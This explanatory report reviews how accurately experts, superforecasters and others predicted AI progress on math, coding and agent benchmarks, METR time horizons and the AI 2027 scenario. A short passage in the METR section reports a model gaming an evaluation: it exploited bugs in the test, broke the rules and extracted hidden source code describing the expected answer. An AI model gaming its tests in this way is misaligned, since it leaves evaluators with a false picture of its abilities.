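People who forecast after seeing Minerva's result did much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly lower than he expected, and the MMLU score fell at the 66th, slightly higher than he expected. The Metaculus community did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were reasonably accurate on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. Their median in mid-2022 was 72.5%, whereas GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

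Steinhardt made his MATH forecast partly by listing possible improvements and estimating how much each would add. He expected only some of them to happen, but most did. He also forgot that future models would train on more data as well as being larger. His forecast was close to the result partly because its errors offset each other.

The contest's rules also affected the result. They barred calculators and training on the test problems. OpenAI's researchers had a method that raised the MATH score by about another ten points, but it used training data that the rules excluded. Under looser rules, Steinhardt would probably have underestimated progress on MATH instead of overestimating it.

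### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about MATH and MMLU too, and about QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of how well a system understands long passages. It also asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

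| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The percentages for the three test scores appear to be the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. The experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and they gave a 5% chance of a score above 95%. A straight line between those two points gives about a 20% chance of a score above 90%, close to the published 21.4%.

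If that reading is correct, the experts' errors on the three tests were modest. They gave a 43.5% chance of a QuALITY result at least as high as the actual one, close to the 50% they would have given if their median forecast had been exactly right. Their forecast for MATH two years ahead was about ten points too low. The superforecasters gave much lower probabilities on every question, and both groups were badly wrong about the Olympiad.

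The superforecasters were slow to take account of Minerva. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. By the final stage in October, they had raised their forecasts considerably, and at least one participant had cited the first year of Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The group's forecasts were still too low.

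Some of the experts may have had information that others lacked. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed, but did not release it until March 2023. One participant declined to forecast MMLU after learning GPT-4's score long before the public did. The other forecasters were partly guessing what an existing system could do.

The tournament also changed Steinhardt's view of experts. In 2022 he had thought, based on informal conversations, that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. A year later he ranked the tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters. He suggested that experts who choose to enter a tournament may be better forecasters than most, and that people think harder when they must commit to a number with money at stake. If he is right, experts' casual remarks will make them look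 worse at forecasting than they are.

These four underestimates are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent ones would be, because the outcomes were related. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 on the experts' probabilities and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. If they always occurred together, the chance of all four would be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The actual chance is somewhere in between. The experts may have been somewhat unlucky, but that is harder to believe of the superforecasters.

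### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which is usually the hardest.

Two well-known writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also published odds on this event in early 2022, after an exchange in late 2021. Christiano, who expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, gave it about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky, who thought sudden jumps were more likely, gave it at least 16%.

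Yudkowsky gave the outcome about twice the probability that the other man did, but neither expected it to happen. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky's view about twice as much as the other's, which is only a small update on a disagreement about how AI develops. On this question alone, Yudkowsky's Brier score would be 0.71 and the other man's 0.85, both very poor, while the tournament's superforecasters would score a worse 0.95.

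The Metaculus community also underestimated the pace of progress. In mid-2022 it expected AI to win gold in about ten years, and it cut that to about seven after Minerva's result. The revised date of around 2029 was still four years too late.

### FrontierMath

The most accurate forecast of the group was for FrontierMath. The AI Digest survey's median forecast was 40%, less than a point below the result for the end of 2025. Of the 132 respondents who gave a usable 80% range, 76.5% gave one that included the result, so they were also about as uncertain as they should have been.

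That accuracy was partly due to timing, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. Epoch AI found that the median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was around 10% above it. The combined median was accurate partly because these errors offset each other.

The starting figure was also misleading. OpenAI had measured o3's 24% itself, but the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, which often give somewhat lower scores. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. On Epoch AI's tests, AI improved by 22 points during the year, whereas a respondent who started from 24% and forecast 40% expected a gain of only 16. Adding those 16 points to 18.7% would have produced a forecast of about 35%, modestly below the final result.

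Epoch AI's analyst overestimated AI progress on FrontierMath. The analyst had expected the 2025 score to clearly exceed 50% and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, because about three-quarters of the problems are at graduate level or below. In hindsight, the analyst had read too much into o3's jump in performance and the problems' difficulty labels. AI could sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument, and could fail on problems labeled easier.

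LEAP's experts forecast FrontierMath scores some months after the AI Digest respondents did, but they expected lower scores. Their median forecasts were 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The questionnaire gave Epoch AI's own figure of 19% as the starting point, which may explain part of the difference. The result for 2025 was almost ten points above the experts' median, but still just within the middle half of the typical expert's range. Members of the public expected 38% by the end of 2027, and AI passed that two years early.

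In their written reasons, panelists with high forecasts argued that mathematics suits language models because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to reward correct ones in training. They also expected gains from letting models reason for longer. Panelists with low forecasts expected progress to level off, and pointed to the shortage of written solutions to problems this hard. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that it takes a kind of creativity that patterns in language do not supply.

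By late 2026 the optimists had clearly won that argument. In July 2025 Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, a set of still harder problems that take experts weeks or months to solve. The best AI score at launch was about 5%. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4 and solved the only problem in it that no AI had yet solved.

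LEAP's question excludes Tier 4, the hardest problems, so this score does not resolve it. But a model that solves almost all of those problems would almost certainly score above 75% on the easier ones. The median expert did not expect a score that high until the end of 2030, and only 23% of the experts expected at least 90% by then. Their forecast for the end of 2025 was somewhat low, but their forecast for 2030 now looks about four years too slow.

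### Two predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, had come third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she gave AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's mathematics Olympiad. She also gave it about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch and by the end of the year, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She scored both predictions in August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

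The Olympiad prediction came true in July, when several AI systems earned a perfect 42 points. The other prediction is harder to judge. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Fortune (2026) reported that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, that summer. But Cotra had specified that AI must write the paper, and several people told her that it could not yet explain its research well enough. She concluded that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit", since she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics.

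Cotra's Brier score depends almost entirely on that ruling. Her average for the two predictions is 0.34 if AI wrote a publishable paper, which is worse than answering 50% both times, and an excellent 0.04 if it did not. The mathematics clearly arrived faster than she expected, even though several people whose views she respects had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too optimistic about AI.

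### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By mid-2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put it above 81% and a quarter below 30%.

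For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, forecast 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The problems' history suggested a low number, because they were on average about a century old and only one had been solved. But Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and the claim influenced his forecast more than anything else.

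Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, although another company produced a proof first. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof by an internal AI system. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the system proved that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI also released a version of the proof that a computer can check.

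OpenAI's own researchers were surprised. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company set a new model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, eventually using as many as 10,000 AI agents at once. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said researcher Noam Brown. Outsiders had little hope of forecasting the date well if people with access to the best model could be that wrong a week ahead.

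There is some dispute about how much the proof settles, because it relies on an outside force acting on the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force. Scientific American reported that the problem as written is solved, but that many experts have in mind a version without the force, and some may call the result a loophole. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced a stronger solution.

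On the same day, 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with Claude. Three months earlier, Howlett had reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem.

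According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge said that he guided the search for the proof and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Two independent Lean organisations endorsed the result the next day.

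Even people who had seen the Navier–Stokes result did not expect another Millennium problem to be solved so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, but he was speculating in an interview, so his guess deserves less weight than the superforecasters' probability.

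LEAP's 20% also looks much too low in substance. If the experts spread that probability evenly from mid-2025 to the end of 2030, they gave about a 5% chance of a solution by September 2026, or about 7% if they allowed two years for official recognition. They may reasonably have put more of the probability in the later years, in which case the solution was even more surprising to them.

### Why the Millennium question may still resolve No

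LEAP's question resolves Yes only if there are credible reports from the Clay institute that someone has found a solution. A proof accepted by a computer is not enough. If people found the solution with AI's help, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part is original and important, and "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

Under the institute's prize rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Mayland put the chance of meeting the 2027 deadline at only 2%, because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. To meet the 2030 deadline, a solution would have to appear by the end of 2028. The institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay would push recognition of the 2026 proofs to 2033.

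The institute has indicated that it will not hurry. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reported on 6 December that computer checking alone does not satisfy the rules, which also require mathematicians to understand the proof. That may take a long time, because the proof is 17 million lines of code with no accompanying paper.

LEAP asks whether the institute has reported a solution, not whether it has awarded the prize, so a statement before the award might be enough for a Yes. The condition about AI's contribution could be disputed. Mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, some of the five specialists may doubt that AI was necessary. The Navier–Stokes proof is a safer basis for a Yes, because an AI system produced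 it.

The experts could therefore get a good Brier score for 2030 even if they badly underestimated AI. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the answer is No and 0.64 if it is Yes. LEAP's official resolution tests how well experts predicted the institute's behaviour, so judging whether they foresaw AI's mathematical ability requires comparing their forecasts with the dates of the proofs.

Metaculus (2024) sets even stricter terms. It asks when an AI "operating independently" will settle a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer, from only 17 forecasters, is December 2035. The Riemann proof would not count, because Alpöge guided the work. The Navier–Stokes proof might count once a journal publishes it, and the median would then be several years too late.

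### How many separate surprises?

More than a dozen forecasts in these contests were too low, but most of the underestimates trace back to about four advances. The first was the larger and better-trained language models of 2022, including Minerva, which worked through problems step by step. GPT-4 followed in 2023 and accounts for much of the error on MMLU. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before answering, an approach that led to the jump on FrontierMath and the Olympiad gold. The systems that began solving research problems in 2026 account for the rest.

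Even four may be too many, because each advance built on the one before, and a forecaster who underestimated how far such methods could go would have been wrong every time for the same reason. If the four were independent and forecasters had no bias, they would underestimate all four about 6% of the time. That would be suggestive but not conclusive, and the true figure is higher because the advances are related. Counting only the big jumps also leaves out the quieter periods, when forecasts were often good. Steinhardt and Metaculus did well on MATH in the year after Minerva, and so did AI Digest's respondents on FrontierMath in the year after o3.

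Forecasters were most often wrong when a new method arrived between the forecast and the result. They could extend a trend for a year but underestimated the chance that something would break it. In mathematics, nearly all of these breaks sped up progress, and they came often enough that forecasts for several years ahead fell far behind the results. The 2021 forecasts for MATH, Metaculus' date for Olympiad gold and LEAP's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 all became outdated in this way.

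Most of the tests that forecasters misjudged have answers that a person or computer can check, which helps labs train models on similar problems. That can't be the whole explanation, because the answers to adversarial CIFAR-10 are just as easy to check and progress there was slower than forecast. General language models can attempt competition problems, exam questions and theorems, so each improvement in those models raised several scores at once. Classifying images altered to fool a classifier was a separate research problem and gained little from the same advances.

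## Software engineering and computer-using agents

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI's ability to write software and operate a computer. In 2025 several people who expected very rapid progress overestimated coding scores, and some of them were then too cautious about 2026. Expert panels with more moderate views underestimated progress on the software questions they answered. Whether progress has beaten forecasts also depends on the measure, because AI does much better on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark than on the messier work of a research lab.

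### Four benchmarks in 2025

The AI Digest survey asked respondents to predict the best scores by the end of 2025 on four tests of practical computer work. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that users reported in real Python projects, and the AI must write code that fixes each one. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking contests that require the AI to find and exploit a weakness in a program. OSWorld tests simple jobs on a desktop computer, such as adding page numbers to a document.

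| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | Overestimate |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very slight underestimate |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | Underestimate |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Underestimate |

Respondents expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach the maximum soon after they started climbing steeply, as scores on other tests often do. They also argued that AI companies compete on this test and that its tasks suit models trained to reason before answering. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and has no firm explanation for the shortfall. Faulty problems probably don't account for it, since they make up an estimated 5–10% of the test. But in Epoch AI's own runs, all the models together had solved only 87% of the problems,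 slightly less than the median forecast for a single model.

The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. Judging from the few dozen respondents who explained their answers, many based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend in scores. Others misjudged what companies would report rather than what AI could do: they expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence of hacking ability might attract scrutiny.

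Forecasters who predicted low scores on OSWorld argued that language models are bad at interpreting images. AI can do much of the test without using the graphical interface, though few respondents probably knew this. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result don't come from quite the same test.

The RE-Bench forecast may have been less accurate than it looks. On this benchmark, the code that the AI starts with scores 0 and a solution by human experts scores 1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher. Some respondents also forecast scores above 1.82, the highest average the seven problems allow.

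Most respondents had allowed for errors of this size. About 86–87% of their 80% ranges contained the result for SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and OSWorld, so those ranges were slightly wider than necessary. Respondents were too confident only on Cybench, where 70% of the ranges contained the result.

Expecting very fast progress helped on some of these questions and hurt on others. Several staff of the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for such expectations, took the survey. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They beat most respondents on Cybench. Compared with other respondents, Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they overestimated progress.

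### Harder programming problems

LEAP's experts made a much larger error in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives their forecasts for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

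Benjamin Todd, a panelist who writes about AI, forecast 23% for the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. He blames part of his error on misreading low scores. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a single-digit score can climb quickly even if the pace of research doesn't change.

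These percentages come from a set of only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI could already do. LEAP's question also counts the best score on any version of the test, so lucky results raise the answer. The experts' forecast for 2030 was still far too low, but the jump from 7% to 33% exaggerates how much AI improved in those weeks.

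### How METR measures time horizons

Most benchmarks become uninformative once AI solves nearly all the tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to create a scale with no upper limit by measuring the length of task that AI can complete. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark.
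2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate.
3. An AI agent attempts each task several times, usually six.
4. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, where it crosses 80%, is shorter.

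The curve is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success declines. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.8 and that GPT-5 has roughly a one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

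A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI with a two-hour horizon may still be unable to do some two-hour tasks in a programmer's job, because the people METR times are new to the code and take longer than someone who knows the project, and because METR's tasks have clearer goals than most real work.

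METR can locate the 50% point precisely only if it has plenty of tasks that the agent usually completes and plenty that it usually fails. Once an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the curve could cross 50% just beyond them or far beyond them, so the error bars widen. On an ordinary test, the error bars narrow as the score nears 100%, because a score that high leaves little room for error.

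Long time horizons are hard to measure precisely. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks in METR's collection were longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. METR had timed people on only five of those 19 tasks and estimated how long the others would take. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

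Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its result depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model exploited bugs in the test or broke the rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for errors in the times humans took to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

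A steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extended the trend assumed that this unevenness would not matter.

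### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was then about 5 hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If a 5-hour horizon doubles every d months, it reaches 5 × 2^(12/d) hours after a year, so the answer depends on which past trend continues. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, worked through three:

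| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days (about 7 months) | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days (about 4 months) | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had not done all of these calculations in January. She used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised the estimate to 24 because growth might have sped up. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and 20% on more than about 40. Her median implied a doubling time of 5.3 months, slower than either recent trend. Both trends led to horizons she had considered unlikely.

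She also dated the 5-hour figure to the start of January, although Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Using the release date raises the three figures to about 19, 53 and 68 hours.

Cotra, who had since joined METR, had withdrawn the forecast by 5 March. She did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, but she no longer thought it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure it at all. If it grew from Opus 4.6's 12 hours at the 2025 rate, it would reach almost exactly 100 hours.

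METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The updated collection includes much longer tasks, and the exponential trend continues, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

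If a working week means 40 hours, the result is at about the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, so her median was too low. Her March guess may prove too high, because a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months takes almost five months to grow from 40 hours to 100. But OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since GPT-6 Astra, so the final figure for 2026 could be well above 40 hours.

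A year earlier, Cotra had made the opposite mistake and, by her own account, overestimated almost every benchmark score for 2025 except FrontierMath. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, but not nearly as fast as he had thought possible.

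Cotra came closer with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. In January the top score was 154, by Gemini 3 Pro, and the top score had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She forecast that this trend would continue, reaching 169 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI reported in its November newsletter that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169. Her forecast was a modest underestimate, since the extra five points would have taken about four months at the earlier rate.

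Some of the acceleration was specific to Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). The best score from any company grew by less than Anthropic's. Google held the record in January and Anthropic held it in November, so part of Anthropic's gain was catching up.

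### What LEAP's panel expected

LEAP's spring 2026 question was about the 80% horizon instead. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports similar medians of 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public.

These medians match the old trend of doubling every seven months almost exactly. The record time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Doubling every seven months would bring it to 3.4 hours by 31 December, and doubling every four months would bring it to 6.4 hours. The respondents may not have done this calculation, but their forecasts did not allow for the faster growth since 2024. Just before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's forecast.

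Todd did better with a forecast of about 6 hours. He had made lower forecasts in early 2025 because he couldn't tell whether the fast trend would last, and he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. Cotra's 24 hours was a similar compromise. Both approaches were reasonable given the uncertainty, but they led to underestimates because the faster trend continued.

The 80% horizon has probably risen a good deal since May. GPT-5's 80% horizon was a little under a fifth of its 50% horizon, and at the same ratio GPT-6 Astra's would be about 7 hours. This rough estimate is twice what LEAP's experts forecast and close to the 8 hours that the median expert expected by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037.

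### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is the best-known forecast of very rapid progress. In it, AI takes over programming at the leading company in early 2027 and AI research soon after, and AI far more capable than people follows within the year. By contrast, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave human-level machines a 50% chance of arriving by 2047.

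The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought it more likely than not that events would run behind the scenario. A modest delay would be consistent with this and would not show that their median forecasts were too early.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compares how fast each quantity moved in 2025 with the pace predicted in its own AI 2027 scenario. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

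| Category | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Well behind: 74.5% by mid-2025, against a forecast of 85% |
| 80% time horizon | 1.04 times the pace of the corrected graph, 0.66 times that of the original |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Behind |
| OpenAI's revenue | Slightly ahead |
| OpenAI's valuation | Behind: $500 billion in October, against a forecast of June |
| Computing power | Mostly on schedule, except perhaps the largest training run |

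The overall figure depends on how one combines the predictions. The average of all 15 is 0.75 and the median is 0.84. But seven of the 15 concern computing power, and the forecasters care more about what AI can do, so they preferred to give each category equal weight, which made their own forecast look worse.

The grade for the time horizon forecast depends on which line one uses. The graph that accompanied the scenario showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. In August, when GPT-5 managed 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post called this strong evidence against the scenario's model. The authors later found that they had drawn the line incorrectly. The corrected line comes from the model they had built by April 2025, so it doesn't rely on hindsight, and progress in 2025 matched it closely. But readers in 2025 saw the original, faster line, which clearly overestimated progress.

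The forecast was wrong about AI's effect on research largely because it started from too high an estimate of how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. A METR experiment later found that the tools of that time had slowed experienced open-source developers down.

The scenario also contained predictions without numbers, and the authors judged most of these to be on schedule. For example, they predicted that companies would advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants that could order a meal or add up a budget, but that few people would use them regularly. ChatGPT's agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 with a demonstration of booking a trip, fits that description. These verdicts deserve less weight than the numerical ones because the authors were grading their own loosely worded claims.

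The same authors moved their expected dates later during 2025, but after that year they underestimated progress. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. METR's figure in November was shorter than either.

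Later gradings put reality closer to the scenario. In October, Todd wrote that events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) found in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that reality was ahead on one measure, how much AI was speeding up AI development. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If so, the speedup from AI had reached a level that the scenario did not reach until five months later. But METR's range for the total acceleration is wide, and a figure near the bottom of it would shrink or remove that lead.

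Time horizons, by contrast, have fallen behind even the corrected line, which reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was about one week, and the 80% horizon is always shorter. The scenario's model assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last, but the doubling time was about 3.5 months in 2025 and is still about 3.6. If the 80% horizon is now near 7 hours, LEAP's experts forecast about half the actual value, and the *AI 2027* line was more than ten times too high.

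### Benchmark tasks and real work

Some critics think forecasts based on time horizons look far worse when compared with real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures OpenAI and Google published on the tasks their models complete internally. He estimated that, at 80% success, the METR-style horizons of comparable models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons implied by the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

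These ratios don't mean that Cotra's or LEAP's forecasts were too high, because those forecasts were about METR's tasks. METR has also warned against applying its horizons to other work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to areas such as computer use and self-driving. METR reports that horizons in other areas grew at similar exponential rates but differed greatly in length. It also reports that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

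Naam's objection is stronger against *AI 2027*, because it used time horizons to estimate when AI could replace programmers. In a follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it was unclear what horizon would be long enough, or whether any would be. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

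Recent tests of judgement also show a gap. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

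Cotra made one forecast that depends on this kind of work. In January she gave a 10% chance that, by the end of 2026, the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace of progress. Several other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, including some who generally expect faster progress than she does. After seeing Opus 4.6, Cotra decided 10% was about right. The METR and Epoch AI results make the event very unlikely by 31 December. If it doesn't happen, she will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, but that could not show whether she or her critics had the better estimate, because an event with a true 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten.

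## Games

The best-known story of AI arriving early comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Some experts had thought such a win was about ten years away, as commentators reported, but others had named dates that were about right. In chess, the most famous forecast named a date 30 years too early. In 2016, AI researchers also forecast dates for several other games. The forecasts that went wrong were mostly for games that the machine had to learn as quickly as a person, or games in which labs lost interest.

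### Chess

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years. He published the forecast with his colleague Allen Newell the following year. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years later than they had predicted.

People still quote this forecast because it was so wrong, which makes it a poor guide to what most researchers of the time expected. Open Philanthropy (2016) reviewed past AI predictions and found that later writers commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known predictions from 1956 to 1973.

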